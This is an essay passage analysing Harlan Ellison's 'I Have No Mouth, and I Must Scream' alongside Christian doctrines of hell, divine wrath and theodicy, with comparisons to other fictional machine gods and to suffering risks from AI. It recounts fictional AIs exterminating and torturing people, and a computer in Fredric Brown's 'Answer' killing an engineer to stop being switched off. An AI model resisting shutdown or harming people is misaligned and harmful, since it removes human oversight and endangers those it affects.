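# Hell, divine wrath and theodicy in fiction about machine gods that torment people

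## The story of AM and the religious ideas needed to read it

"I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" is a science fiction horror story by the American writer Harlan Ellison about a computer that has wiped out the rest of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture them. The magazine *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction* published it in March 1967, and it won the Hugo Award for best short story the following year. The computer, AM, is the best-known machine god in fiction, meaning a computer with powers that people traditionally attribute to God, such as control over bodies, minds and death. Critics have read the story in religious terms since at least the 1970s, mostly by comparing AM with God and the plot with the Bible, and at least one has written about its debt to Dante's picture of hell. People now also bring up hell when discussing the real-world worry that advanced AI could one day cause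 suffering on an enormous scale.

The story takes place after a third world war. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each built a vast underground computer to run the war, which had grown too big for people to manage. The three machines merged into one, which became conscious and named itself AM. It killed nearly everyone on Earth and took five survivors into its caverns. When the story opens they have been there for 109 years. AM keeps them half-starved, prevents them from killing themselves, and alters their bodies and minds as it likes.

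Ted, the youngest, is the narrator. Benny was a brilliant university professor, and AM has made him ape-like and insane. Gorrister was a conscientious objector who made plans, and now he is indifferent to everything. Nimdok is known only by the odd name AM gave him for its own amusement. He sometimes wanders off alone and comes back in a terrible state. Ellen is the only woman, and AM has tampered with her sexual desires.

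They have not eaten for five days when Nimdok becomes convinced that there is canned food in the ice caverns, about a hundred miles away. They set out on foot. AM shows them an image of Gorrister hanging upside down with his throat cut. It destroys Benny's eyes when he tries to escape. It sends a hurricane from the wings of a gigantic bird, and while Ted is unconscious it enters his mind as a steel pillar with its hatred of human beings written on it in neon letters. When the five reach the ice, they find stacks of cans but have nothing to open them with.

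Benny, maddened, attacks Gorrister and begins to eat his face. Ted realizes that they cannot kill themselves, but that AM may be too slow to stop them killing one another. He stabs Benny and Gorrister with a spear of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok the same way, and Ted then kills Ellen. AM cannot bring them back, and it turns its whole fury on Ted. He narrates the ending some hundreds of years later, and his last line is the story's title. By then AM has turned him into a soft, slow, jelly-like thing that cannot hurt itself, with a distorted sense of time and an intact mind.

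Ellison claimed to have written the story in a single night, though he wrote in his original introduction that it took a year and a half. Frederik Pohl, the editor of *IF*, toned down some of the narrator's curses and cut the sexual material, which later editions restored. Ellison co-wrote a computer game based on the story in 1995, and he played AM in both the game and a 2002 BBC radio version.

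Almost everything a reader learns about AM's motives comes from Ted, an unreliable narrator. He insists that AM has never tampered with his mind. Encyclopedia.com's study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* likens him to Edgar Allan Poe's narrators, who also protest their own sanity, and notes that the reader has no outside source to check him against. Any explanation, religious or otherwise, of why AM hates people therefore depends on the word of a man AM has held captive for over a century.

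### Three positions on hell

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* divides Christian disagreements about hell into how long it lasts, what it feels like and what it is for. On the traditional view, called eternal conscious torment, the damned suffer forever as punishment for sin, and escape is impossible.

The imagery comes from scripture. In the Book of Revelation, the devil and everyone whose name is missing from the book of life go into a lake of fire, where the torment continues day and night for ever. The Qur'an also describes unending fire, with God giving the damned new skins as the old ones burn away so that they keep feeling it. Augustine, the North African bishop (354–430) who did much to shape Western doctrine, took the fire literally and held that it burns the body without consuming it. Other traditionalists object that this makes God a sadist, and treat the fire as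 an image of the mental suffering of frustration, despair, regret and self-loathing.

Annihilationists believe that the damned finally cease to exist. They can point to the end of Isaiah, where the faithful look at the dead bodies of the rebels, since corpses feel nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their best argument starts from the old doctrine that things exist from moment to moment only because God sustains them. If hell is complete separation from God, nobody could exist there. An annihilationist can still believe that the damned are consciously punished first, and some think God ends their existence out of love for them.

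Universalism is the view that everyone is saved in the end. Some universalists think no other outcome is possible, while others think a person could refuse God for ever but that nobody will. Most universalists still believe in a temporary hell, partly to make sense of the warnings in scripture.

According to the free will view, God leaves the damned in hell to respect their choice rather than to punish them. This view is about hell's purpose, so a believer can combine it with either endless suffering or annihilation.

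The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* sets out three claims that cannot all be true: God seeks to win over every person equally; God's love succeeds in the end with everyone it seeks; and some people remain separated from God for ever. Augustine's followers deny that God seeks everyone equally. The Arminians, named after the theologian Jacobus Arminius, deny that God's love is certain to succeed, because free people can refuse it. Universalists deny that anyone remains separated for ever. Eternal torment and annihilation both count as permanent separation, so a church council could condemn universal salvation in 553 without, strictly speaking, committing the church to everlasting conscious torment.

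### What divine wrath answers

Divine wrath is God's anger at wrongdoing. In the Bible, it falls on Pharaoh's charioteers in the Red Sea, and God threatens it against those who oppress foreigners, widows and orphans. Paul tells the Romans that God's wrath is against every kind of wickedness.

McCarthy's *Divine Wrath and Human Anger* (2009) shows that early Christian writers found God's anger awkward. Their culture had produced some 25 treatises on how to control one's temper. Aristotle had defined anger as a painful desire for revenge over a perceived slight, and Seneca thought that angry people had the same symptoms as the insane. Some Christians denied that God was ever angry. Others accepted God's wrath but insisted that it was nothing like the human passion. They believed it guaranteed that justice would be done in the end, and that fear of it kept people from sin. Augustine, who belonged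 to this second group, wrote that God's anger is a just retribution that involves no emotional disturbance.

An earlier North African writer, Lactantius, was less willing to deny that God feels anger. In *A Treatise on the Anger of God*, he considered four possibilities: a God with anger but no kindness, with kindness but no anger, with neither, and with both. Only the last made sense to him. He argued that loving good people means hating wickedness, and that a master who treated a good servant and a bad one alike would be unjust and foolish. In his view, God destroys the guilty for the benefit of the good, so even his anger is partly kind. Lactantius spent very little time on the God with anger and no kindness. He thought such a being would be a torturer and executioner instead of a judge, and he was sure that nobody had ever believed in one. AM, at least as Ted describes it, comes close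 to being that kind of God.

Modern writers are often more comfortable with the idea that God has emotions. A book chapter on the e-book service Perlego, *Wrath and the Emotion of Anger*, compares God to a parent whose daughter is bullied at school, and rejects the comparison with a judge who sets personal feelings aside. Augustine's account of a calm God is very different, but in both accounts God's wrath is a response to a real wrong, which is what makes it possible to call it just.

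### The problem of evil and the task of a theodicy

The problem of evil is the argument that suffering counts against the existence of a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* sets it out as four claims:

1. God is all-powerful.
2. God is all-knowing.
3. God is perfectly good.
4. Evil exists.

None of these directly contradicts another. The contradiction appears once one adds what the first three seem to imply. An all-powerful God could prevent every evil, an all-knowing God would know about every evil and how to prevent it, and a perfectly good God would want to. If so, there should be no evil, but there is. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's well-known 1955 statement of the problem, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Mackie on the problem of evil*, uses only three claims: God is omnipotent, God is wholly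 good, and evil exists. The puzzle is much older than Mackie, since Lactantius answered a version of it that he credited to the Greek philosopher Epicurus.

One way out is to drop a claim. Rabbi Harold Kushner dropped the first in a best-selling 1981 book, arguing that God feels for those who suffer but lacks the power to help. Most believers want to keep all four, so they question whether a good God would want to prevent every evil. A good mother may let a doctor hurt her baby with a needle if the injection protects the child from polio. She has what philosophers call a morally sufficient reason, and perhaps God has one too.

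A theodicy is an attempt to supply that reason. The word comes from the Greek for "God" and "justice", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* covers many candidates, including free will and the growth of character. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Problem of Evil*, a complete theodicy must describe, for every evil that actually occurs, a state of affairs that it is reasonable to believe in and that would justify an all-powerful, all-knowing being in allowing the evil. (A defence need only show that such reasons probably exist, not what they are.) A good that came out of the suffering justifies it only if the good outweighs the suffering and could not have been achieved any other way. The mother in the polio case accepts the needle only because she has no painless way to protect her child, whereas an all-powerful God would seem to have one, so the case is weaker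 than it looks.

Many philosophers now prefer a probabilistic version of the argument. They accept that God and some evil could both exist, but argue that the particular evils in the world, such as children dying slowly of cancer, make God's existence unlikely. A theodicy also has to explain those evils.

Hell is a hard case of the same problem. The argument is that a perfect God would damn nobody without a morally sufficient reason, and no such reason can exist, so a perfect God damns nobody. Those who believe in both a perfect God and damnation must hold that such a reason can exist, and they usually appeal to justice or human freedom. The problem arises only for a being that is supposed to be good, so nobody needs to defend AM in this way.

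### Suffering risk and the comparison with hell

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred in total on Earth so far. Possible sources include superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human, and the settlement of space, which could lead to endless wars or spread the suffering of wild animals to other planets.

The worst s-risks remind people of hell because they involve extreme suffering for enormous numbers of beings, with no end in sight and no escape. Where the cause is an AI, the victims are also subject to a mind far more powerful than they are. But the definition of an s-risk doesn't require sin, punishment, anger, or anyone who wants the suffering to happen. Animals starving on a distant planet would qualify if there were enough of them. AM hates its five captives and torments each of them personally, so in this respect its treatment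 of them is much closer to the hell that preachers describe than to an s-risk of that sort.

This raises two questions. Which parts of the religious material do Ellison and other writers of such stories keep, change or throw away? And if the fear of vast suffering caused by AI resembles the old doctrine of hell, is that a reason to doubt the fear, or does it only explain why people picture that suffering the way they do?

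## A machine with God's name and some of God's powers

Ellison gives AM God's name by stages. In the version that *IF* (1967) printed, Gorrister explains the name to the captives round a fire as they try to keep the newly blinded Benny from crying. People first used the letters to mean Allied Mastercomputer, and then Adaptive Manipulator. Once the machine had become conscious and linked itself up, they called it an Aggressive Menace, but by then it was too late to do anything about it. Finally the machine called itself AM, which Gorrister takes to mean "I am", as in "I think, therefore I am". Gorrister has told this story a thousand times, and it is the nearest thing the captives have to a creed. When he skips the beginning, Benny beats the floor with his fist until he goes back.

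The name also comes from the Book of Exodus. God speaks to Moses from a bush that burns without burning up, and sends him to lead the Israelites out of slavery in Egypt. Moses asks what he should tell them God's name is. God answers "I AM THAT I AM" (Exodus 3:14) and tells him to say that "I AM" has sent him. Gorrister never mentions this, but AM later appears to the captives as a burning bush, so Ellison evidently had the passage in mind.

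In later editions, strips of computer tape interrupt the text to represent AM talking. Darren Harris-Fain compared the editions in a 1991 essay, reprinted in Encyclopedia.com's study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. He reports that Ellison eventually had the strips designed to read "I think, therefore I AM" and "Cogito ergo sum", the Latin original. Of the collections he checked, only one, from 1987, put them in the right places. Hardly any reader can decode the strips, in which AM repeatedly announces its own existence.

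### "I am" in Exodus and in Descartes

The two sources of the name have different implications, and the critic John Ower based his reading of AM on that difference in *Manacle-Forged Minds* (1974). "I think, therefore I am" comes from the French philosopher René Descartes, who was looking for something he could not doubt. He could doubt his senses and even his body, but not that he was thinking, and therefore that he existed. That left him with a self that is purely a mind, observing a material world it is not part of.

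Ower thinks such a mind is bound to be miserable because it can perceive, understand and manipulate the world but never join it. He compares it to Tantalus, who in Greek myth stands forever within sight of food and water he cannot reach. The mind also knows that its own nature causes its misery, so it turns against itself and whoever made it that way.

On Ower's account, God's "I am" is different because God did not come from anything, nobody else decided what he would be, and he needs nothing outside himself. He is alone and perfectly happy. AM is also alone, but people made it and set its limits, and it has no inner resources to sustain it. Ower cites Ted's explanation that AM hates people because it could not wander, wonder or belong, and "could merely be". This makes the name a bitter joke, since God lacks nothing by simply existing, but the machine might as well be in a coffin. Ower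 concludes that AM resembles God but is really in the position of Satan.

This is a lot to infer from a few words of Ted's. Ted also describes the problem more practically than Ower does: people built AM to think, then left it stuck underground with nothing to do with its thoughts. A computer that could move around and had work to do might not have minded having the kind of mind Descartes described. The contrast with God still holds, though, because it requires only that AM dep​ends on its makers for what it is.

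The Hebrew is more of a difficulty, because God's answer to Moses can also mean "I will be what I will be", and two verses earlier God uses the same verb when he promises to be with Moses. Read that way, the name has less to do with self-sufficiency than with staying beside people in trouble. AM also stays beside its people, but its presence causes their suffering.

### The parodies of Exodus

In Exodus, God sends plagues on Egypt until Pharaoh lets the Israelites go, then feeds them in the desert on the way to the promised land. Ellison's captives also cross a wilderness in search of food, and AM repeatedly copies God's signs and deliberately distorts them.

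The first is manna, the food that God leaves on the ground for the Israelites each morning, which tastes of wafers made with honey. On the second day of the march, AM sends some down while the captives lie under a blistering artificial sun. It tastes of boiled boar urine, and they eat it. (Ower quotes the animal as a bear, so it would be unwise to make much of the fact that the law of Moses forbids pork.)

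Later, under the North Pole, AM speaks through a burning bush to tell five starving people that if they want to eat, they can kill the hurricane bird, whose head is as large as a Tudor mansion. When Nimdok demands weapons, the bush vanishes and leaves two crude bows with arrows and a water pistol. In Exodus, by contrast, the voice from the burning bush tells Moses that God has seen his people's suffering and will bring them to a land flowing with milk and honey.

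As the captives trudge away from the bird, AM nails their shoes to the floor and starts an earthquake. A fissure swallows Ellen and Nimdok. That night a "heavenly legion" carries them back while a celestial choir sings "Go Down Moses", and the archangels circle a few times before dropping the mangled bodies. A while later the two are walking behind the others again, Ellen with a limp. "Go Down Moses" is a spiritual that enslaved African Americans sang, and its refrain is God's order to Pharaoh to let his people go. AM has its angels sing it while returning two prisoners to captivity. Ellen is Black, which makes the choice of song crueller still.

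The captives are also a chosen people of a sort. God picks Israel out of all the nations, and Deuteronomy attributes the choice to love rather than to anything impressive about the Israelites. AM picked five people out of billions, and none of them knows why it chose five or why it chose them. Ower sees this as the election of Israel in reverse. AM chose the five so that it could hate them, and instead of a promised land they get endless captivity, like Israel's in Egypt.

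AM takes the roles of both God and Pharaoh in Exodus. It sends boils and locusts, as God does, and it keeps slaves, as Pharaoh does. But God sends the plagues to end the slavery, a purpose AM does not share.

Ellison drew on more than Exodus. Ower sees a travesty of the Crucifixion in the opening image of Gorrister's body hanging head down, and Harris-Fain compares AM strolling through Ted's brain with God walking in the Garden of Eden before he rebukes Adam and Eve. The "slough of despond" that the captives pass through comes from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and the "country of the blind" from H. G. Wells. The hurricane bird is supposedly Norse, but Ted's name for it, Huergelmir, doesn't quite match any name in the sagas. *Goat Song, by Poul Anderson*, a post on the book blog From the Heart of Europe, gives a likely explanation. Ellison was writing the story at a noisy authors'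 conference in 1966 when he asked the science fiction writer Poul Anderson about a point of Norse mythology, and Anderson, caught off guard, gave him a slightly wrong answer.

In the 1967 text, AM takes on the trappings of God but never claims to be God. Ted draws that conclusion at the end of a fit of terror and paranoia, when he prays for release and it strikes him that, if there was a God, "the God was AM".

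### How AM measures up

Theologians usually describe God as all-powerful, all-knowing, present everywhere, eternal, the creator of everything and perfectly good. AM comes close to having some of these attributes.

AM's power over its captives is almost total. It makes hurricanes, earthquakes and a sun. It has kept five people the same age for 109 years, keeps them alive for months without food, and reshapes their bodies at will. But it cannot leave the Earth, and four of its prisoners die in the ice cavern because it reacts a moment too late to save them.

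An essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School counts AM among science fiction's "omniscient digital deities". AM does know a great deal. Ted wonders whether it built the bird from its knowledge of everything that had ever been on the planet, and it can inspect the inside of his head. Yet it does not see what he is about to do with a spear of ice. Some theologians think that not even God can know a free choice before someone makes it, but that limit would not excuse AM, because Ted had already made his choice.

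AM comes closer to omnipresence, at least from the captives' point of view. Its builders had honeycombed the planet with machinery before it woke up, so the captives, who never leave the caverns, cannot get away from it. Ted says they live in its belly, and they hear it giggling above and all around them. But AM exists only on Earth, and it suffers because it cannot wander, which a God who is everywhere would have no need to do.

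AM also seems likely to last for ever, but unlike an eternal God it had a beginning, when it woke up in the middle of a war. It can, however, interfere with other people's time. By the end it is speeding up and slowing down Ted's sense of time so badly that he thinks he has spent ten months saying the word "now".

The shortcoming critics usually find in AM is that it cannot create life. George Slusser, in a 1977 book on Ellison that the Encyclopedia.com guide cites, argued that AM is no god for this reason, even though it can stop the survivors from dying. LitCharts' *God Humans and Free Will* agrees, and adds that people made AM, whereas gods make people.

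The story itself is less clear. In the 1967 text, Ted never says that AM cannot create life. He says, when three of the others are dead, that AM "was not God" because it could not bring them back. Harris-Fain infers the broader claim from the fact that Ellen has had no children in 109 years with four men, although one would expect AM to want more people to torture. The hurricane bird is evidence against this claim, since it breathes, shrugs its wings and goes to sleep. But it may be only an elaborate puppet, since Ted expects it to vanish when AM tires of it.

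Ellen and Nimdok's recovery after the earthquake is also puzzling, because they come back as mangled bodies and are soon on their feet. If they had died, AM could revive the dead then but not in the ice cavern. More probably, they were still alive. Ted calls himself and the others "immortal, yes, but not indestructible", which suggests that AM can repair almost any injury if it acts before the person dies.

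AM can apparently keep people alive indefinitely but cannot make or remake a single one, which would be a peculiar combination of powers for a god. Descartes thought that keeping a thing in existence, as God is supposed to do for everything, takes the same power as creating it. AM's captives can also escape it by dying, whereas in most Christian teaching nobody escapes God that way. The story's ending depends on this escape being possible.

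AM shows little of God's goodness. It tells Ted that if the word "hate" were engraved on every tiny stretch of its 387 million miles of circuits, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels. Harris-Fain suggests that AM may also love people, since it sustains the captives and, if Ted is right about Ellen, gives some of them pleasure. But AM seems to feed them mainly so that it will have someone to hurt. In the Bible, God's dealings with Israel serve a larger purpose, while LitCharts points out that AM does not seem to have any grand plan for its prisoners. AM is angry about its own situation, whereas even the God with anger and no kindness, whom Lactantius refused to take seriously, would have been angry about something else.

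### What Ellison added in 1979

People who know the story from a recent edition have probably read a more theological version than the one published in 1967. Harris-Fain compared the magazine text with four of Ellison's own collections. In the early versions, Ellison seems to switch between "he" and "it" for AM without much care. From 1979 on, the switching looks deliberate, and Ted explains that he mostly thinks of AM as a thing without a soul, but otherwise thinks of it as male, a father and a patriarch.

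| Passage | *IF*, March 1967 | Collections of 1967 and 1971 | Collections of 1979 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time matters to... | "it" | "him" in 1967, "it" in 1971 | "him ... it ... AM" |
| Striving for perfection | "he" | "he" | "it" |
| What AM is | "He was a machine" | the same | "AM wasn't God, he was a machine" |
| AM as a father | absent | absent | "God as Daddy the Deranged" |

Two of Ted's most important statements about God were already in the 1967 magazine version. About halfway through, he decides that God is AM, and in the ice cavern he decides that AM is not God after all. As far as the reader of that version knows, he believes AM is divine until he discovers something it cannot do. Ellison's 1979 revision adds a denial well before the ice cavern, while Ted is describing how AM entered his mind, so the deaths in the ice only confirm what he has already said. In this version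 he also contradicts himself within a few pages, though he is not very consistent in any edition.

Ellison's story "The Deathbird", published in 1973 between the two versions, probably influenced "Daddy the Deranged". Harris-Fain notes that the story also portrays God as mad.

### Is the story an attack on God?

Ower reads AM as the opposite of the Christian God of love. The God of the Old Testament can be terrifying, but Ower thinks his anger comes from righteousness, justice and love, while AM has only the anger. The comparison therefore favours God, because it shows what his power would be like without his goodness.

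Ower blames people for AM's hatred. In his account, God made human beings out of love, and they fulfil themselves by loving God back, which Ower calls a circle of love. But human beings made AM to fight a war, and it hates them in return. Ower also hears a pun on "man" in AM's name. He considers Ellison's attitude essentially conservative, because Ellison judges computers by a theology that science has supposedly made obsolete.

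Charles Brady, writing in 1976, thought that Ellison did mean to attack a God. Harris-Fain reports that Brady took the target to be a puppet-master God who controls everything from behind the scenes. Brady argued that this God is an idol rather than the real one, so the story is ultimately neither blasphemous nor atheistic.

Harris-Fain disagrees. He thinks Ellison meant the story to be blasphemous, if not atheistic, and quotes Ellison telling interviewers that there is no God and that "We are God." If the story reflects that view, there is no real God for Brady to separate from the false one. People make gods in their own image, and AM is the sort they make at their worst. If the word "God" still has a use, it is as a name for human nobility, which Harris-Fain finds in Ted.

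The three critics did not all read the same text. Ower quoted from a 1970 anthology and Brady wrote three years before the revision, so neither could have seen the phrase "God as Daddy the Deranged", which was in the text Harris-Fain read.

In another of the 1979 additions, Ted calls AM "a jealous people". This garbles Exodus 20:5, in which God calls himself a jealous God who punishes children for their fathers' sins down to the third and fourth generation. Harris-Fain points out how well the verse fits AM. Nothing in the story shows that any of the five helped to build the war computers, and Gorrister marched for peace. So Ower's idea of a reversal does not quite work, because AM is doing roughly what the God of Exodus says he will do, but for longer. Ower might have answered that in the next verse God promises mercy to thousands of those who love him, while AM offers it to no one.

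Ower has a good case on the 1967 text alone. The manna, the bush and the song each turn something kind that God does in Exodus into a cruelty, and the parody depends on the reader remembering the kindness. The revised text and the interviews favour Harris-Fain. Brady's position is harder to argue with, but this is slightly suspicious, because if any cruel God is automatically an idol, no author could blaspheme by describing one. Brady and Harris-Fain may not be contradicting each other, since Brady is judging the story itself and Harris-Fain is judging Ellison's intentions.

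Joseph Francavilla, whose 1987 essay the Encyclopedia.com guide also summarises, described AM's similarities to the God of the Old Testament but likened the ending to Manichaeism, an ancient religion in which good and evil are equally old rival powers. On this reading, neither Ted nor AM can end their struggle. The comparison seems to overstate AM's status, because humans existed long before AM and created it.

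### "Answer", SUM and SHODAN

Other writers have machines that claim to be God more openly. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story only a few paragraphs long, engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine with all the knowledge of all the galaxies, and ask it whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." One of them jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. John Spence (2022) and Calum Chace, in *Favourite relevant SF short story*, both quote the story.

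Like AM, this machine is made by joining smaller ones together, and the word "now" implies that it had a beginning. But it claims to be God in its first sentence, and Brown gives it no grievance or history. The reader learns that it is powerful and intends to stay switched on, but the story ends before revealing whether it is good.

The computer in Poul Anderson's "Goat Song" (1972) is called SUM, which is Latin for "I am" and the last word of "cogito ergo sum", so its name is a Latin version of AM's. Anderson wrote the story after watching Ellison work on his at the 1966 conference, and he asked for Ellison's consent because the two were similar. From the Heart of Europe reports that Anderson remembered the shared idea as a computer that stores the personalities of the dead so that it can resurrect them. This memory is odd because the climax of Ellison's story depends on AM being unable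 to bring anyone back.

SUM runs a stable and rather passionless world. Everyone wears a bracelet that holds a record of their soul. When they die, SUM collects the record so that it can rebuild them, young again, when society is ready. The narrator, a singer called Harper whose lover has died, says this is not a promise but only "an announced policy", and he suspects it is a lie. SUM keeps the population constant, so there may never be room for the dead.

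SUM can raise the dead, and every seven years it re-creates its human representative, the Dark Queen. It agrees to give Harper his lover back if he will be its prophet and if, like Orpheus in the Greek myth, he can walk out without turning to look at her. SF Magazines' *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction #249, February 1972* recounts how he fails at the last moment and a robot takes her away. SUM then tells him that he will be a useful source of information as an enemy. Harper goes mad for a time, and later smashes his bracelet with an axe and urges everyone else to do the same. AM rages because it cannot raise the dead, whereas SUM can but hardly ever does, and SUM does not seem to hate anybody.

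SHODAN, the artificial intelligence in the 1994 computer game *System Shock*, shares AM's contempt for people but has a much higher opinion of herself. She runs a space station. After a hacker, whom the player controls, removes her ethical restraints for a corrupt executive, she turns much of the crew into mutants and cyborgs and prepares to attack the Earth. In one recorded message she pictures the survivors praying to her and decides that "God" is a suitable title. She boasts of shaping new forms of life as she pleases, which AM cannot do. The same hacker later defeats her, whereas AM is still in charge when Ellison's story ends.

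## Punishment that never ends

A person in great pain usually dies of it, passes out or grows numb, so a writer who wants torment to last forever has to explain why none of this happens. Ellison has AM prevent deaths, repair and remake bodies, stretch time, and raise the captives' hopes to dash them. Christian writers had worked on parts of this problem for well over a thousand years before him.

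### How to make torment last

In Standard Ebooks' *Book XXI*, an English text of the part of *The City of God* that deals with hell, Augustine answers critics who thought that any body that can suffer must also be able to die. He begins with salamanders, which naturalists said live in fire, and certain mountains in Sicily that had burned since ancient times without burning away. He had also tested the meat of a peacock served to him at Carthage by having a slice of the breast put aside. After thirty days it did not smell, and after a year it was only drier and a little shrivelled. Augustine thought that if God could give peacock meat this property, he could give human flesh whatever it needs to burn for ever.

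His other argument is that pain is a sign of life, because only living things feel it. Pain can kill people, he says, only because the bond between soul and body is so weak that the soul leaves under great pain. The first death drives the unwilling soul out of the body, but in the life to come God will make the bond unbreakable, so that the second death "holds the soul in the body against her will".

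AM's captives are in something like this second death. They also resemble the people in Revelation whom locusts torment for five months without killing them, and who look for death and cannot find it. Augustine's God changes the nature of human flesh once and then has no need to stand guard, but AM leaves its captives with bodies that can still starve and bleed, so it has to keep watch and step in whenever one of them is about to die. After the deaths in the ice cavern, AM comes closer to Augustine's approach by giving Ted a body that cannot harm itself. Ted says AM no longer has to worry about him running headlong into a computer bank, holding his breath until he faints, or cutting his throat on a piece of rusty metal.

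Endless punishment requires the body to be repaired as well as kept alive, because a ruined body has less left to hurt. In the Qur'an, the damned receive new skins. In Greek myth, Zeus chains Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for human beings, to a rock, where an eagle eats his liver every day and it grows back every night. In the *Inferno*, the part of Dante's fourteenth-century *Divine Comedy* that describes hell, a devil with a sword slashes the people who stirred up conflict, and their wounds close as they walk round the ditch before he slashes them again. AM gets the same effect by stopping its captives from ageing and repairing their injuries.

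AM also damages minds, which may reduce its victims' suffering. VoegelinView's *Abandon All Hope* discusses a passage in which Dante asks his guide, Virgil, whether the damned will suffer more after the Last Judgment, when they get their bodies back. Virgil says they will, because the more complete a thing is, the more it feels both pleasure and pain. By that rule Benny, who has lost his reason, should suffer less than he would have as a professor. Locke, in *I Have No Mouth & I Must Scream*, a 1998 review on Ellison's website, suspects that AM has left some remote part of Benny's mind aware of what he used to be, though Ellison gives no clear sign of this. AM leaves Ted's mind intact, so the same doubt doesn't arise about his suffering.

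AM can also fit more suffering into the same period by changing how fast time seems to pass. If saying "now" normally takes half a second, and Ted really spent ten months saying it, as he thinks he did, AM stretched time for him by a factor of about 50 million. At that rate, less than three hundred years in the caverns would feel longer than the age of the universe. Ted is only guessing at the figures, but a machine with this power could inflict an enormously long punishment without lasting forever.

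The television series *Black Mirror* uses the idea more systematically. A student's survey of hells in science fiction, written for a course at Bowdoin College, describes the 2014 episode "White Christmas", in which a company copies people's minds to use as household assistants. When one copy refuses to work, her trainer speeds up her sense of time so that she spends several months with nothing to do. Another copy, of a man who has confessed to murder, is punished for thousands of years. In "Black Museum", visitors can take home a keychain that holds a copy of a prisoner's mind, in agony in the electric chair forever. Copying removes AM's main difficulty, because a victim without a body can't starve or be stabbed to death.

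People can also grow used to misery if it never changes. Gorrister has stopped caring about anything, so AM can hardly disappoint him. Everyone who enters Dante's hell must abandon hope, according to the inscription over its gate, but AM needs its captives to keep some. Ted suspects from the start that the canned food is a trick, and he reminds the others of a frozen elephant that AM once led them to expect. They go anyway because they are starving. Harris-Fain compares the result with a Tom and Jerry cartoon in which the cat and mouse are shut in a house with only canned food and can't work the can opener because they lack opposable thumbs. He thinks Ellison, who loved cartoons, may have got the joke from this one. Ower applied the myth of Tantalus to AM itself, but it fits the five starving people in front of the cans at least as well.

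### Ellison's debt to older hells

Ellison wrote in a preface that he had to go into the future to write the story. Jeremy Withers (2017), in *Medieval and Futuristic Hells*, argues that he had to go into the medieval past, because the *Inferno* powerfully influenced it. A medieval influence doesn't fit the usual picture of the New Wave, the 1960s science fiction movement to which the story belongs. Its writers are known for turning away from earlier science fiction and towards avant-garde artists such as the painter Salvador Dalí and the novelist William S. Burroughs. One of them, J. G. Ballard, called H. G. Wells a disastrous influence on the genre. Withers also complains that critics looking for the sources of recent science fiction mostly ignore everything before the Enlightenment.

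The ice cavern is good evidence for his view. The lowest circle of Dante's hell is a frozen lake, where Dante meets Count Ugolino, whom The Paris Review describes as the last great sinner of the poem. Ugolino is gnawing the head of Archbishop Ruggieri, who had locked him in a tower with his children and left them to starve. Like Dante, Ellison's captives travel through one horror after another until they reach the ice, where one starving man starts to eat another's face. Ted's fate may also have a model in Dante's wood, where people who killed themselves have become thorn trees that can speak only when someone breaks a branch. AM turns Ted into something that can't kill itself or speak.

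These resemblances do not prove that Ellison had Dante in mind. Locke also hears the *Inferno* in the story, along with Milton, Sartre and Poe, but admits that all of them may only be reference points that help a reader grasp it. *Frankenstein*, which Locke finds the most helpful comparison, could have been the source of the ice but not of the gnawing, and the two together are hard to put down to chance.

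Joseph Francavilla, whose 1987 essay the Encyclopedia.com guide summarises, looks mainly to Greek myth. He argues that Ellison both uses and subverts mythical hells, above all the story of Prometheus. In his view, AM contains the dark half of human nature and Ted the half that brings fire, although Ted brings his companions death. Francavilla also finds that Ellison's heroes depart radically from the pattern in Joseph Campbell's *The Hero with a Thousand Faces*. Campbell's hero leaves home, survives an ordeal and returns with something that helps his people, whereas Ted has no people to return to. Ted also has no rescuer, while in the best-known versions of the myth Heracles eventually frees Prometheus. Francavilla thinks the story's biblical images feel timeless for a similar reason: there is no sense that the world will ever rebuild itself, so they belong more to myth than to Christian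 history, which is supposed to move towards a goal.

Harris-Fain also compares AM to Kronos, the Titan who swallowed his children so that none of them could overthrow him. Ted says AM has eaten the captives but will never digest them. In the myth, Zeus frees his brothers and sisters alive and rules in their father's place, whereas Ted frees his companions by killing them, and he and AM are then stuck in the underworld together.

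### Do AM's punishments fit?

Dante's punishments follow a rule called contrapasso, which Robertson describes in *Compassion and Contempt* as a punishment that mirrors the sin a person committed on Earth. The word appears only once in the poem, when the poet Bertran de Born, who had turned a prince against his father the king, walks up carrying his severed head like a lantern. He explains that his head was cut from his body because he parted two people who belonged together.

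AM tailors its torments to its victims. It took away Benny's intellect and Gorrister's concern for the future. In most editions Benny had also been handsome and gay, and AM gave him the face of an ape, huge genitals and an appetite for Ellen. Locke interprets Benny's attack on Gorrister in the ice cavern as intellect, reduced to an animal, feeding on compassion that has become apathy.

This reverses Dante's contrapasso. A reader can usually work out from one of Dante's punishments what the person did wrong, but AM's punishments show only what was good about its victims. Locke plausibly attributes Benny's treatment to AM's mixture of jealousy and self-loathing. It is unclear whether Nimdok fits the pattern, since nobody knows anything about his past. The 1995 game is closer to Dante because it gives the captives guilty pasts. AM may tailor its torments, but its choice of victims seems less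 deliberate. Harris-Fain calls its decision to punish these five and kill everyone else "fairly arbitrary".

Ted's final form comes closest to Dante's rule. AM complains that people gave it a mind and nothing to do with it, and it leaves Ted with a working mind in a body that can do almost nothing. Harris-Fain points out that AM has no mouth either, because it can express itself only through violence and strips of code that nobody can read. This would be an exact punishment for building AM, but Ted did not build it. He did deprive it of four of its five companions, and the punishment fits that too, since he is now alone.

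### The proportionality objection

A punishment can match a crime in kind and still be far too much. If a wrong deserves a finite amount of suffering, constant pain that never ends will eventually exceed it. Suppose the wrong deserves an amount D and the wrongdoer suffers at a constant rate of p a year. After t years the total is p × t, which is more than D once t is greater than D ÷ p. Milder pain only takes longer to reach D. If someone deserved a million years of agony, a toothache one millionth as bad would add up to the same amount in a trillion years, and an endless punishment would continue after that.

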